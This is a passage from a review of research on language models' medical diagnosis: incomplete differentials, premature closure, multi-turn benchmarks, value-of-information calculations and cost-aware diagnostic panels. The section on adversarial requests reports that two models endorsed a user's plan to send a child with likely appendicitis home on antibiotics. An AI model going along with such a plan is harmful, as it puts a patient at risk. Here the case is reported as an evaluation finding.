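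The results should include how many patients' diagnoses changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong, since a small net gain can hide many of both. Running each version several times would show how many diagnoses change by chance when the list stays the same. The test also needs more patients than DynamicDx had. Halving the width of its intervals would take about four times as many patients, roughly 280, and even then the test could easily miss a true difference of 5 points between two lists.

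## Incomplete differentials and diagnoses given too early

The models in DynamicDx rarely listed the true cause on their own, but those patients had unusual neurological conditions. Researchers have found that, on more ordinary written cases and without retrieval, models leave plausible diseases out of the differential and give a diagnosis before the evidence supports it.

### Twenty-one models and an all-or-nothing score

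In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference. The models came from OpenAI (GPT-4o, o1, o1-Pro, o3-Mini, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5), Anthropic (Claude 3 Opus, 3.5 Haiku, 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet and 4.5 Opus), Google (Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro, 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3.0 Flash and 3.0 Pro), DeepSeek (V3 and R1) and xAI (Grok 3 and Grok 4).

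In each case, the model answers questions about the differential, then about tests, the final diagnosis and treatment, and it receives more facts along the way. The questions ask for all the answers that apply. Medical students compared each reply with the answer key and counted it as a failure unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one.

By that rule, every model failed more than 80 percent of the questions on differentials but less than 40 percent of those on final diagnoses, according to HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026), a news report on the study. Yet the models' overall accuracy was 81 to 90 percent.

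An all-or-nothing rule turns modest differences in accuracy into large ones. Suppose that a question has n options, and that the model judges each one correctly with probability p, independently of the others. Then:

chance of full credit = pⁿ

With six options, the model fails to get full credit 82 percent of the time when p is 0.75 and 39 percent of the time when p is 0.92. A 17-point difference in judging single diseases therefore becomes a 43-point difference in the failure rate.

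The strict rule seems to account for about half of the gap between differentials and final diagnoses. Under that rule, the gap is more than 40 points for every model, while Rao and colleagues' own statistical model puts it at 21 points. With partial credit, accuracy was about 75 percent on differentials and 85 to 95 percent on final diagnosis and treatment, according to the medical website Peter Attia MD. The rest of the gap is a real weakness, which some of the same researchers had already found in ChatGPT. In *Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow* (2023), ChatGPT did worst on the initial differential and best on the final diagnosis.

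How the models failed is less clear. Rao and colleagues conclude that models "collapse prematurely onto single answers". In an interview for Healthcare Innovation's *Implications of AI Chatbots Performing Poorly at Differential Diagnosis*, the senior author, Marc Succi, described the failure as not getting the "full list". The failure rate fits either description, because a reply would fail whether it named one disease out of five, four of them, or all five and a sixth that didn't belong.

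The models also had some help in reaching their good final diagnoses. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* notes that they received the next set of facts even when their differential was wrong. In a clinic, doctors use the differential to decide which tests to order, so if it omits a disease, they might not look for evidence of it.

The results probably understate what models can do now, because Rao and colleagues left search and optional reasoning settings off and stronger models have appeared since. But the family doctor Susana Manso García pointed out in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis* (2026) that the models may have seen these public cases in training.

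No doctors took the test, so nobody knows how many would have passed under the same rule. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024) does compare a model, o1, with two senior physicians, on 79 emergency patients at a Boston hospital. At triage, when staff know least, o1's differential contained the right diagnosis or a very close one for 65.8 percent of patients, compared with 54.4 and 48.1 percent for the physicians. By admission, the figures were 79.7, 75.9 and 68.4 percent. Epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, reports similar triage results for 76 patients in the version published in *Science* in April 2026.

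These findings are compatible with Rao and colleagues' results. The emergency study measured whether the list contained the patient's actual disease, while the MSD questions tested whether it contained every disease worth considering. A model can do well on the first measure by naming likely diseases and still omit an unlikely but dangerous one that a doctor would want to rule out.

### Questions with the right answer removed

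In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested whether five models would abstain when none of the options was correct. They took 500 licensing-exam questions from MedQA, removed the correct option from half of them, and told the models they could abstain if no option was appropriate. The models still chose an answer to 55 to 81 percent of the altered questions. On AfriMed-QA, a similar set from African medical schools, the range was 53 to 82 percent.

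Handler and colleagues then added a safety prompt telling the models to abstain unless highly confident that an option was clearly correct. They also tested open-ended questions with a different safety prompt. The table shows how often (in percent) each model answered when it should have abstained, before and after the safety prompt.

| Model | MedQA, right option removed | HealthBench conversations | Adversarial requests |
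|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64 → 42 | 21 → 16 | 74 → 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81 → 65 | 25 → 19 | 59 → 51 |
| Grok 3 | 75 → 29 | 24 → 16 | 90 → 76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55 → 48 | 34 → 28 | 77 → 62 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78 → 53 | 45 → 38 | 91 → 82 |

On MedQA, the safety prompt cut the share of impossible questions the models answered from an average of 71 percent to 47 percent. Grok 3 improved most, but it also got fewer of the unaltered questions right. The prompt was worth using for the other four models, which lost only about one point of accuracy on unaltered questions across the two collections. However, they still answered 42 to 65 percent of the impossible MedQA questions.

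It is debatable how much can be learned from this about clinical behavior. An exam question normally has a right answer, so choosing the least bad option is sensible, and many doctors might do the same. The format clearly matters, since Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowing When to Abstain* that an explicit option to abstain made models abstain more safely, while larger models and more elaborate prompts brought little improvement.

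A more serious objection is that the altered questions give complete information about the patient but no right option. A careful model could work out the disease and notice that it isn't among the options. The disease of the 45-year-old woman with tiredness and sore joints, by contrast, may well be on the model's list, but the model doesn't know how long her joints stay stiff. A model's score on the altered questions is poor evidence of whether it would ask her that, but much better evidence of what it would do with a closed candidate list that omits the patient's disease.

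The models' rankings also differ by format. Claude Opus 4.7 did worst on MedQA but best on the adversarial requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on MedQA but second worst on the HealthBench conversations, so its exam result would have been a poor guide to its safety in conversations. With only five models, these differences could be due to chance.

### Open-ended questions and safety prompts

HealthBench is a collection of health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. Handler and colleagues tested models on 861 of its questions, and the models answered too readily on 30 percent of them on average. That average includes 250 questions that contained enough information for a direct answer, so the models could not make this error on them. Without those questions, the average is about 42 percent.

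The models did worst on questions that lacked context but didn't sound urgent, answering 73 to 96 percent of them without asking for clarification. When a question suggested an emergency, they failed to recommend urgent care or otherwise escalate in only 5 to 36 percent of cases. Handler and colleagues infer that models respond to signs of danger but not to missing information.

The high rates for the less urgent questions depend partly on how premature closure is defined. Handler and colleagues illustrate it with Grok 3's reply to a patient who described recurrent hand tremors with little context. Grok 3 gave a detailed differential and interim advice, then recommended follow-up care. But a model that lists several possible causes has not settled on one. The initial prompt had also asked for a "clear, direct" response. The rates are good evidence that models seldom ask before they answer,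 but weaker evidence that they commit to a single disease too soon.

The safety prompt lowered the overall HealthBench rates by only 4 to 8 points. It told the models to recommend immediate care in a possible emergency and to express uncertainty when they lacked information. It did not tell them to ask the patient anything, so the small effect does not mean that an instruction to ask would fail.

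Physicians wrote the adversarial requests to provoke unsafe answers. In one, a five-year-old has classic signs of appendicitis and the user asks for notes sending the child home with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed the plan with and without the safety prompt, sometimes while naming appendicitis as the most likely diagnosis. Their mistake was complying with the request, which a better differential would not have prevented.

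GPT-5.4 judged all the open-ended answers, including its own, and had the lowest rate on HealthBench. Claude Opus 4.7, as a second judge, agreed with it fairly well (0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement), but was also one of the models tested.

### Cases revealed one part at a time

In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) controlled when evidence arrived to see when models commit to a diagnosis. Their benchmark, MINT, has 1,035 exam and teaching cases, each split into about nine parts on average. They tested three commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini), four open general models (Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B, OLMo-2-7B and GPT-OSS-20B) and four medical models (Med42-8B, Med42-70B, MedGemma-4B and MedGemma-27B).

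In one condition, the model saw the diagnostic question and its answer options first, then received the case one part per turn. Its instructions were to wait if the information was insufficient, and it could change its answer later. In the other condition, the parts came in the same order but the question came last.

When the question came first, more than 55 percent of answers came within the first two turns. The chart accompanying this result covers only GPT-5-mini, and the models varied widely. The table shows six models on nine-turn cases. All values except the average turn are percentages.

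| Model | Average turn of first answer | Never answered | First answer correct | Correct with whole case at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 7.2 | 46.7 | 77.3 | 86.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5 | 22.0 | 90.1 | 96.5 |
| o4-mini | 4.1 | 2.2 | 82.0 | 96.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 3.7 | 1.6 | 80.4 | 96.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.1 | 1.1 | 67.8 | 90.0 |
| Med42-70B | 1.0 | 0.0 | 40.7 | 90.7 |

Med42-70B almost always answered from the question and options alone, before it had any information about the patient. Claude Sonnet 4.6 waited much longer, and its first answers were nearly as accurate as its answers to complete cases. But those accuracy figures exclude the 22 percent of cases it never answered, even after seeing all the evidence. Its first answer was correct in about 70 percent of all nine-turn cases, compared with 79 percent for GPT-5-mini, which answered earlier. Waiting can therefore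 lead to fewer correct diagnoses if the model doesn't answer once it has enough evidence.

### Corrected answers, spoiled answers and held-back questions

Withholding the question until the end raised accuracy by an average of 20 points over the models' first answers when the question came first. The largest gain was 62.6 points, for Med42-70B on one set of skin cases. These gains overstate the method's benefit, because they come from comparing answers based on part or none of a case with answers based on all of it.

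Comparing the two final answers is fairer, since the model has seen the whole case both times. On the MedQA cases, GPT-5-mini's final answer was right 94.8 percent of the time with the question first and 95.0 percent with the question last, and o4-mini's was right 93.6 and 94.8 percent of the time. Answering early barely lowered these models' final accuracy. Med42-70B scored 68.3 percent with the question first and 79.0 percent with it last, so its early guesses seem to have influenced how it read the later evidence.

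The stronger models recovered because they changed many more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong. GPT-5-mini made the first kind of change in 20.0 percent of MedQA cases and the second in 1.7 percent. Its first answer was wrong in 23.5 percent of cases, so it eventually corrected about 85 percent of its errors, while changing about 2 percent of its right answers to wrong ones. Fang and colleagues put the ratio of corrections to new errors at up to 10.6 for commercial models. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, changed a right answer to a wrong one in 16.0 percent of MedQA cases and corrected a wrong answer in 9.6 percent.

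A wrong first answer is therefore most dangerous when someone acts on it. If the woman with sore joints reads "osteoarthritis" and closes the chat, the model never gets the facts that would have changed its answer.

Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holding back the diagnostic question is a way to study timing but is unrealistic in a consultation, because a patient who describes symptoms is already asking what is wrong. A program could still collect a basic history before it requests a diagnosis from the model. This would prevent the earliest guesses, though the history could still lack the key fact.

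### Laboratory results as lures

Fang and colleagues use the term "lures" for findings that are especially likely to prompt an answer, and laboratory results were the strongest they identified. In 249 MedQA cases with laboratory results, they placed the results at turn 2, 5 or 10. When the results came at turn 2, GPT-5-mini gave its first answer at that turn in 75 percent of cases. The figure was 88 percent for diseases that doctors diagnose mainly from laboratory tests and 45.5 percent for the others.

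When the results came at turn 5, they triggered a first answer in only 14 percent of cases, and at turn 10 in only 8 percent. Part of that drop is unavoidable, because the model had often answered by then.

A model that answered "rheumatoid arthritis" as soon as the woman's anti-CCP test came back positive would be wrong for about 43 of every 100 patients like her, although the result looks decisive. Some other laboratory results do nearly settle the diagnosis, so answering in response to one can be reasonable.

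Fang and colleagues' data don't support their advice to save such laboratory results for later turns to avoid an accuracy drop of up to 23.3 points. Moving the results from turn 2 to turn 10 left GPT-5-mini's first-answer accuracy at 77 percent and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 72 to 69 percent. The 23.3 points are the difference in accuracy between Claude's first answers when the question came first and its answers when the question came last, and the laboratory results came at turn 10 in both conditions. The laboratory results had a much larger effect on when the models answered than on how often they were right.

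### Newer models

More recent models name the right disease more often, but they don't always do the clinical work that should support the diagnosis. *KlinikeBench* (2026), a September test of 31 models on 333 tasks, also checked whether the model asked the necessary questions and took the required clinical actions. Claude Opus 5 gave the right diagnosis in 90.7 percent of tasks but met the test's standard for success in only 29.4 percent. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 87.4 and 24.3 percent. This standard is also strict, so the component scores are more useful. Claude Opus 5 covered 89.9 percent of the necessary questions but completed only 44.1 percent of the required actions.

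Recent models also differ in how readily they commit to an answer. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested nine models on 1,586 cancer-care questions based on guidelines. About 84 percent of the questions required the model to request more information before acting. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro went beyond what was safe or committed too early on about 21 percent of the questions, and the other seven models did so on 4 to 8 percent.

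### Missing, ranked too low or chosen too soon

Accuracy alone may not show how models' faults differ. *DIPSY* (2026) evaluated GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B as doctors in psychiatric interviews and found that models with similar accuracy behaved differently. Some kept a broad but unselective differential, some worked from a short and effective one, and Qwen3 235B tended to commit to a diagnosis early.

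Suppose the woman has rheumatoid arthritis and the model answers "osteoarthritis". The model may never have listed rheumatoid arthritis as a possibility. In that case, the remedy is to widen the differential by retrieving candidate diseases or prompting the model for alternatives, including dangerous ones. More questions would help only by luck, because a model that hasn't listed rheumatoid arthritis is unlikely to ask about morning stiffness.

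Or the model may have listed rheumatoid arthritis third, although the patient had already reported swollen joints and an hour of stiffness every morning. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models*, a study of emergency intensive care, treats a correct diagnosis ranked second or third as a separate type of error. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the wrong first diagnosis for a patient with asphyxiating thoracic dystrophy, a rare bone disease, but included the right one in its differential. A longer list would not fix this error and could make it worse. The model needs to weigh the existing findings better, which might take training on similar cases or a passage comparing the correct disease with the one ranked first. A doctor who reads the whole list may also catch the error.

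The model may also have answered after her first message, before it had information about the swelling, the stiffness or the anti-CCP result. In that case it should have asked for more information, recommended the test or deferred.

To tell these faults apart, a researcher can give the model the complete record and ask for a ranked differential. If the right disease is still absent, the model needs a wider list. If it is present but not first, the problem is ranking. If it comes first, the model had answered too early. Most of GPT-5-mini's errors in MINT came from answering too early, since it answered about 95 percent of the MedQA cases correctly once it had all the evidence. MINT could not test whether a model would leave out the right disease, because the right answer was always among the options. Hou and Hu's models mostly had a ranking problem. They usually put the wrong syndrome first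 even with the complete record, so waiting for it would not have prevented most of their wrong commitments.

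## When a question is worth more than a guess

A model that lacks the deciding fact can ask for it, pass the patient to a clinician or guess. Doctors face much the same choice when they consider ordering a test, and Pauker and Kassirer (1980) turned it into a calculation in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*. In their model, a doctor should withhold treatment without testing if the probability of disease is below a "testing threshold", and treat without testing if it is above a higher "test-treatment threshold". Between the two, the doctor should test and use the result to decide whether to treat. The thresholds depend on how reliable and risky the test is and on how much good or harm the treatment does.

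A test helps only if its result could change what the doctor does next. In *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, the "decision threshold" covers telling a patient the diagnosis or referring the patient to a higher level of care, as well as treatment. For a model, these two steps correspond roughly to committing to an answer and deferring, and a question takes the place of the test.

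### The price of a mistake

Take Hou and Hu's illustrative penalties again: 5 for a wrong diagnosis, 1 for a deferral and 0.25 for a question. If the leading diagnosis has probability p, then:

expected cost of committing = 5 × (1 − p)

If a wrong diagnosis carries a penalty of 5 and deferring carries a penalty of 1, committing has the lower expected penalty only when p, the probability that the diagnosis is correct, is above 80 percent. In general, p must exceed 1 − (penalty for deferring ÷ penalty for a wrong diagnosis). Raising the penalty for a wrong diagnosis to 20 would raise the threshold to 95 percent. If that penalty stayed at 5 but the penalty for deferring were 2, perhaps because the nearest clinic is a day's journey away, the threshold would be 60 percent.

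In practice, treatment thresholds vary a great deal between diseases. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* points out that clinicians may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy.

### One question about morning stiffness

Suppose the 45-year-old woman with tiredness and sore joints has a 70 percent chance of rheumatoid arthritis (A) and a 30 percent chance of osteoarthritis (B). Committing to rheumatoid arthritis has an expected loss of 5 × 0.30 = 1.5, while deferring has a loss of 1, so the model should defer if it can't ask a question.

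Now the model can ask one question, about long morning stiffness. In this invented example, 90 percent of patients with A have it, as do 20 percent of those with B. She will answer yes with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. If she does, Bayes' rule raises the probability of A to 91 percent, and committing becomes the action with the lowest expected loss. If she answers no, the probability of B is 77 percent, which is still too low to commit.

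The table repeats the calculation for a question about poor sleep, which 60 percent of patients with A and 50 percent of those with B would report. For each answer, the last column gives the cost of the best action multiplied by the chance of that answer.

| Question | Answer | Chance of answer | Leading diagnosis | Best action | Contribution to cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning stiffness | Yes | 0.69 | A, 91% | Commit | 0.30 |
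| Morning stiffness | No | 0.31 | B, 77% | Defer | 0.31 |
| Poor sleep | Yes | 0.57 | A, 74% | Defer | 0.57 |
| Poor sleep | No | 0.43 | A, 65% | Defer | 0.43 |

Asking about stiffness has an expected loss of 0.25 + 0.30 + 0.31 = 0.86, including the loss from asking the question itself. This is lower than the loss from deferring to a clinician at once. Asking about sleep has an expected loss of 1.25, because she is referred to a clinician whatever she answers, so the question only adds to the loss.

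The value of information is the lowest expected loss without the answer minus the lowest expected loss with it, not counting any loss from asking. For the stiffness question it is 1 − 0.61 = 0.39, so the question would be worth asking if asking added less than 0.39 to the expected loss. The sleep question is worth nothing here, and it would be worth at most 0.08, for a patient who starts at exactly 80 percent.

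The 80 percent threshold applies when the only alternative to committing is deferring. If the model can also ask the stiffness question, asking has the lowest expected loss whenever A is between about 50 and 89 percent likely. At 85 percent, for example, the model is confident enough to commit rather than defer, but committing has an expected loss of 0.75, compared with about 0.61 for asking first.

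### A third disease that is not on the list

The calculation so far assumes that she has one of two diseases. Suppose instead that there is a 20 percent chance she has a third disease, such as lupus, that the list omits, and that half of patients with that disease have long morning stiffness. The probability of A is then 0.56 and the probability of B is 0.24.

A "yes" answer now raises the probability of A to only 77 percent, and a "no" leaves B at 55 percent. Both answers lead to deferral, so asking the question, which was worthwhile before, now results in a loss of 1.25. The only change is how much of the probability lies outside the list.

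A model that didn't account for the gap would do worse. It would calculate the same 0.86 as before, ask the question and commit to A whenever she said yes. That answer would raise the model's confidence, but committing would still be unsafe. The model would wrongly diagnose A in 14.8% of patients like her, and its true expected loss would be 0.25 + 0.74 + 0.35 = 1.34, which is higher than the loss from deferring at once.

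Adding lupus to the candidate list doesn't improve the stiffness question, but it lets the model look for a different one. Asking about a finding present in 90 percent of A cases, 20 percent of B cases and 5 percent of lupus cases would bring the expected loss to 0.98, just below that of deferring. Candidate coverage therefore matters even when the model can ask questions.

### Why the most informative question may be useless

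Many systems choose questions by expected information gain, which is how much a question is expected to reduce uncertainty over the candidate diagnoses. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H(D) = −Σ P(d) × log₂ P(d)

Here d runs over the candidate diagnoses. Entropy is zero when one diagnosis is certain and one bit when two are equally likely. The expected information gain of a question is the present entropy minus the average entropy after its possible answers, a:

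expected information gain = H(D) − Σ P(a) × H(D | a)

In the two-disease example, the stiffness question yields about 0.35 bits and the sleep question less than 0.01, so ranking by information gain leads to the same choice as the cost calculation. But the information gain formula doesn't include costs or actions, so the two methods can lead to different choices.

Suppose that A is 70 percent likely and that B and C are 15 percent likely each. One finding is present in every patient with B, none with C and half of those with A. Asking about it rules out either B or C, a gain of 0.30 bits. But A stays at 70 percent after either answer, so the model defers both times, with a loss of 1.25. Another finding is present in 60 percent of patients with A and 5 percent of those with B or C. Asking about it gains only 0.22 bits, but a yes raises A to 97 percent, and the expected loss is 0.89. The second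 question is therefore better for the patient, although a model choosing by information gain would ask the first.

McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) described how the best cutoff for a test result depends on whether a doctor wants to limit harm to patients' health, limit financial costs or get the most information from the test.

The system *INFOGATHERER (2026)* combines information gain with a stopping rule. It retrieves textbook passages, uses a language model to build a network linking findings to the possible answers, and picks the question expected to reduce uncertainty most. It commits when one answer passes a preset confidence level and abstains if none does before the turns run out. The stopping rule can prevent a rash commitment, but the system can still spend several turns on questions that could never get it to that confidence level.

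When a passage does not single out one diagnosis, the system can also assign belief to a group of diagnoses, which reflects the uncertainty more accurately than a made-up percentage for each. But the group can contain only diagnoses already on the list, so an omitted disease still receives no belief. Before deciding whether to stop, the system divides the group's belief equally among the diagnoses in it.

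### When asking is the safer choice

The case for asking depends on four conditions, all of which the stiffness example meets.

The question has to distinguish between the diagnoses that matter, which the question about sleep did not do. The answer also has to be reliable. If she misreports her stiffness one time in ten, the expected loss from asking rises from 0.86 to 0.99, barely below that of deferring. If she misreports it one time in five, the expected loss is 1.12, and deferring is better. Patients may misunderstand a question or forget the answer, and a model that treats every reply as fact will overestimate what its questions are worth.

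The loss from waiting also has to be small. The 0.25 covers all of that loss, including the chance that she gets tired of the questions and leaves. If the loss exceeds 0.39, the model should defer immediately.

Finally, the model has to update correctly on the answer. If it asks about stiffness but chooses A whatever she answers, the expected loss is 1.75, higher than if it had guessed without asking. This condition may be the hardest to meet, since Hou and Hu's general models improved little even when given an informative history.

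Evaluating questions one at a time can also undervalue asking. In the three-disease example, suppose that each question costs only 0.10. Asking only the stiffness question is still worse than guessing, with an expected cost of 1.10. But if a yes is followed by a second question that is equally good and provides separate evidence, the expected cost falls to 0.95, so the plan is worthwhile even though neither question is worth asking alone.

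Treating answers as yes or no has a similar effect. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* shows that the usual threshold calculation recommends too little testing when a result is a number or a grade, because the best cutoff depends on how likely the disease was before the test. Three hours of stiffness is stronger evidence than 61 minutes, but a model that only asks whether it lasts more than an hour treats them the same.

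A more basic difficulty is deciding whose judgment of the harms and burdens to use. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) points out that the original threshold model did not explicitly include the decision-maker's values and preferences. One patient may accept a long series of questions to avoid a needless appointment, while another may prefer to see a doctor right away.

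### Emergencies

In an emergency the third condition is not met, and the model should escalate before asking more questions. If the woman had a fever and one hot, swollen knee, bacteria might be damaging the joint, and she would need medical care that day whatever the final diagnosis.

Sending her to hospital does not require committing to a diagnosis, so the 80 percent threshold does not apply. Suppose that delaying care for a real emergency does 50 times as much harm as an unnecessary trip. Sending her is then the better choice whenever the probability of an emergency is above 1 in 51, or about 2 percent. A model that kept asking until it was 80 percent sure of an infected joint would have waited far too long. The model can still ask about allergies or medicines, but only after it has told her to go.

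### A benchmark with a price list

Somebody had to supply the probabilities and costs in the worked example. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) at least tested how models spend money when they have to request evidence themselves. Its Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench), developed at Microsoft, uses 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025.

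Each case starts with two or three sentences about the patient. The model or physician being evaluated can then ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis. A separate language model, the Gatekeeper, has the full case and reveals only what each question or test would have uncovered. It refuses vague requests and doesn't interpret results. Another model grades the final diagnosis on a five-point scale. A score of four or five counts as correct because the patient's treatment would be largely the same as for the correct diagnosis.

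A visit costs $300 no matter how many questions the test-taker asks, and ends when they order tests. Extra questions during a visit are therefore free, but each scan or biopsy is charged at a price taken from a large US health system.

Nori and colleagues also built a system called the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and another picks tests that would distinguish between them. A third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, a fourth controls spending, and the fifth checks the panel's work. In some versions, the panel sees the estimated prices of tests and can cancel them.

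In October 2026, *Science* published an updated evaluation with newer models. 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the evaluation's accuracy and cost figures, which the table combines with the 2025 results.

| Year | Test-taker | Correct (%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | GPT-4o alone | 49.3 | $2,745 |
| 2025 | o3 alone | 78.6 | $7,850 |
| 2025 | MAI-DxO with o3 | 81.9 | $4,735 |
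| 2025 | MAI-DxO with o3, budgeted | 79.9 | $2,396 |
| 2025 | MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5 | $7,184 |
| 2025 | Physicians without references | 19.9 | $2,963 |
| 2026 | GPT-5 alone | 78.9 | $8,409 |
| 2026 | MAI-DxO with GPT-5 | 83.2 | $5,430 |
| 2026 | MAI-DxO, budgeted | 80.9 | $2,241 |
| 2026 | Physicians with references | 36 | $4,725 |

With both o3 and GPT-5, the panel raised accuracy by only three or four points but cut costs by more than a third. Nori and colleagues found that, without the panel, o3 ordered tests that were reasonable for the diagnoses it was considering rather than those that would reduce uncertainty most per dollar.

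One patient hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 proposed antibiotic toxicity as a possible cause, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and reached a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel listed poisoning from something in the hospital as a possible cause in its first round, which made it useful to ask the patient about hand sanitizer. The patient admitted drinking it, a test for toxic alcohols supported the diagnosis, and the whole investigation cost $795.

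Requesting evidence one item at a time, rather than in batches, also saved money. On the 56 newest cases, the panel was right 83.9 percent of the time either way, but the average cost was $3,991 with single requests and $5,084 with batches. A batch can include a test that the first result would have made unnecessary. In a clinic, however, single requests could mean more waiting and more needle sticks, which the price list doesn't cover.

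The benchmark does not assign a dollar cost to a wrong diagnosis, so its results cannot show how much testing is worthwhile. Removing the budget from the 2025 panel added two points of accuracy for about $2,340 per patient, or roughly $117,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. That figure is very uncertain because two points is only six cases. Test takers also could not defer, although a referral would often be the right decision for patients this unusual.

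### Physicians with and without references

That missing option matters for the comparison with doctors. The 2025 study recruited 21 physicians in the US and UK, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists. They worked alone on only the newest 56 cases, and could not use search engines, language models or other online sources of medical information. Nori and colleagues banned these sources because the cases and their answers are published online. The physicians spent about 12 minutes on each case.

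Outside the study, these doctors could have looked things up, asked a colleague or sent the patient to a specialist. Under the illustrative penalties used earlier, a doctor who is right 20 percent of the time would incur an average penalty of 4 by committing to a diagnosis and 1 by referring the patient. The study is good evidence that the models solve such cases much better than an unaided generalist, but it doesn't show how they compare with the care such patients would normally get.

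The 2026 evaluation removed part of this handicap. Physicians scored 36 percent with textbooks and online references and 22 percent without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Looking things up evidently helped, but they scored far below the panel even with references. The evaluation still did not include teams of specialists.

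The cost advantage is less clear. Lapid (2026), in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, reports that the researchers found investigations cost less when the orchestrator designed them than when doctors did. In the figures from 字母榜, the budgeted version cost less than half as much as the physicians, but the standard version with GPT-5 cost about $700 more per patient than the physicians with references.

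The original cases included no healthy patients or patients with harmless conditions, so the 2025 study could not measure how often the system would find a disease that wasn't there. The 2026 evaluation added 325 more typical emergency department cases, on which the panel scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will interact with the system and researchers will compare its assessments with doctors' assessments.

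### Invented results and missed emergencies

When a published case did not report a requested test, the Gatekeeper made up a result consistent with the rest of the case. Nori and colleagues had first tried replying "Not Available", but this revealed which requests differed from the original doctors' workup.

Invented results can steer a diagnosis, though. In one case, the panel's leading suspicion was IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder, so it ordered a cheap blood test for the IgG4 antibody. When the result came back normal, the panel moved the disease from first place to third and ordered a biopsy to look for another condition. A useful test should change a diagnosis in this way, but the Gatekeeper had invented the result, and it had access to the final diagnosis. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies flagged eight as possibly inappropriate and concluded that none gave away the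 diagnosis. Their review is reassuring about obvious leaks, but it doesn't establish that invented results are only as informative as real ones. In DynamicDx, the synthetic values raised accuracy by about ten points.

*Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used only recorded results from 9,302 emergency visits for chest pain at a US hospital. If the model ordered a test that the treating doctors had never performed, it was still charged for it and told that no result was available. This avoids invented evidence but brings back the clue that Nori and colleagues had tried to remove.

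Wu and colleagues tested ten open models on 400 of the visits and counted missed emergencies separately. The best model was right about half the time. Each model missed between 24 and 45 percent of time-critical conditions, such as heart attacks and blood clots in the lungs.

Qwen3.8-27B had the highest average score and spent the least, a median of $105 per patient, but it missed 30 percent of the time-critical conditions. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored slightly lower and spent $374, but missed 24 percent. The difference in missed conditions is about eight patients out of 139, so it could be chance. If it is real, Qwen3.8-27B does better when all wrong diagnoses are penalized equally, but a large enough penalty for missed emergencies would reverse the order.

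Other researchers have tried to improve how models choose tests. The system in *GraphDx (2026)* chooses them by an explicit calculation on a map of diseases, findings and costs. It raised diagnostic success from 50–68 percent to 79–93 percent, depending on the model and the test set, and cut test costs by 20 to 54 percent. In *CDPR (2026)*, a single small model trained to choose examinations was more accurate on average than groups of models that discussed each step, and it spent less. The discussions tended to add confirmatory tests. Microsoft's panel avoided some of that expense by assigning one member to object to it.

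## Rare diseases diagnosed from three findings

The case for retrieval is strongest for rare diseases, because there are too many for anyone to remember. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning*, count more than 7,000, each affecting fewer than 1 in 2,000 people. Researchers discover another 260 to 280 rare genetic diseases every year. But knowledge about rare diseases is unusually well organized. Orphanet, a European database, and OMIM, a catalogue of genetic disorders, describe each disease separately, so a program can compare a patient with thousands of them.

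The comparison needs a common vocabulary, since one doctor may write "unsteady walk" where another writes "ataxia". The Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) provides one, with more than 20,000 terms for abnormal findings, including symptoms, test results and features on scans. The terms form a hierarchy. For example, "cerebellar cyst" falls under a general term for any abnormal shape of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that coordinates movement. Linked databases list the findings reported for each disease and often how frequently each one occurs, which is much of the information needed to apply Bayes' rule.

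### DeepRare and the full list of findings

Zhao and colleagues built DeepRare, a system that combines several kinds of retrieval. If the patient's record is free text, a language model extracts the findings, and a program replaces each with the closest HPO term or drops it if no term is close enough. The system then searches the web and medical databases, looks for similar patients in a bank of 67,795 cases, and collects five candidate diseases from each of two older diagnostic programs and five from a language model.

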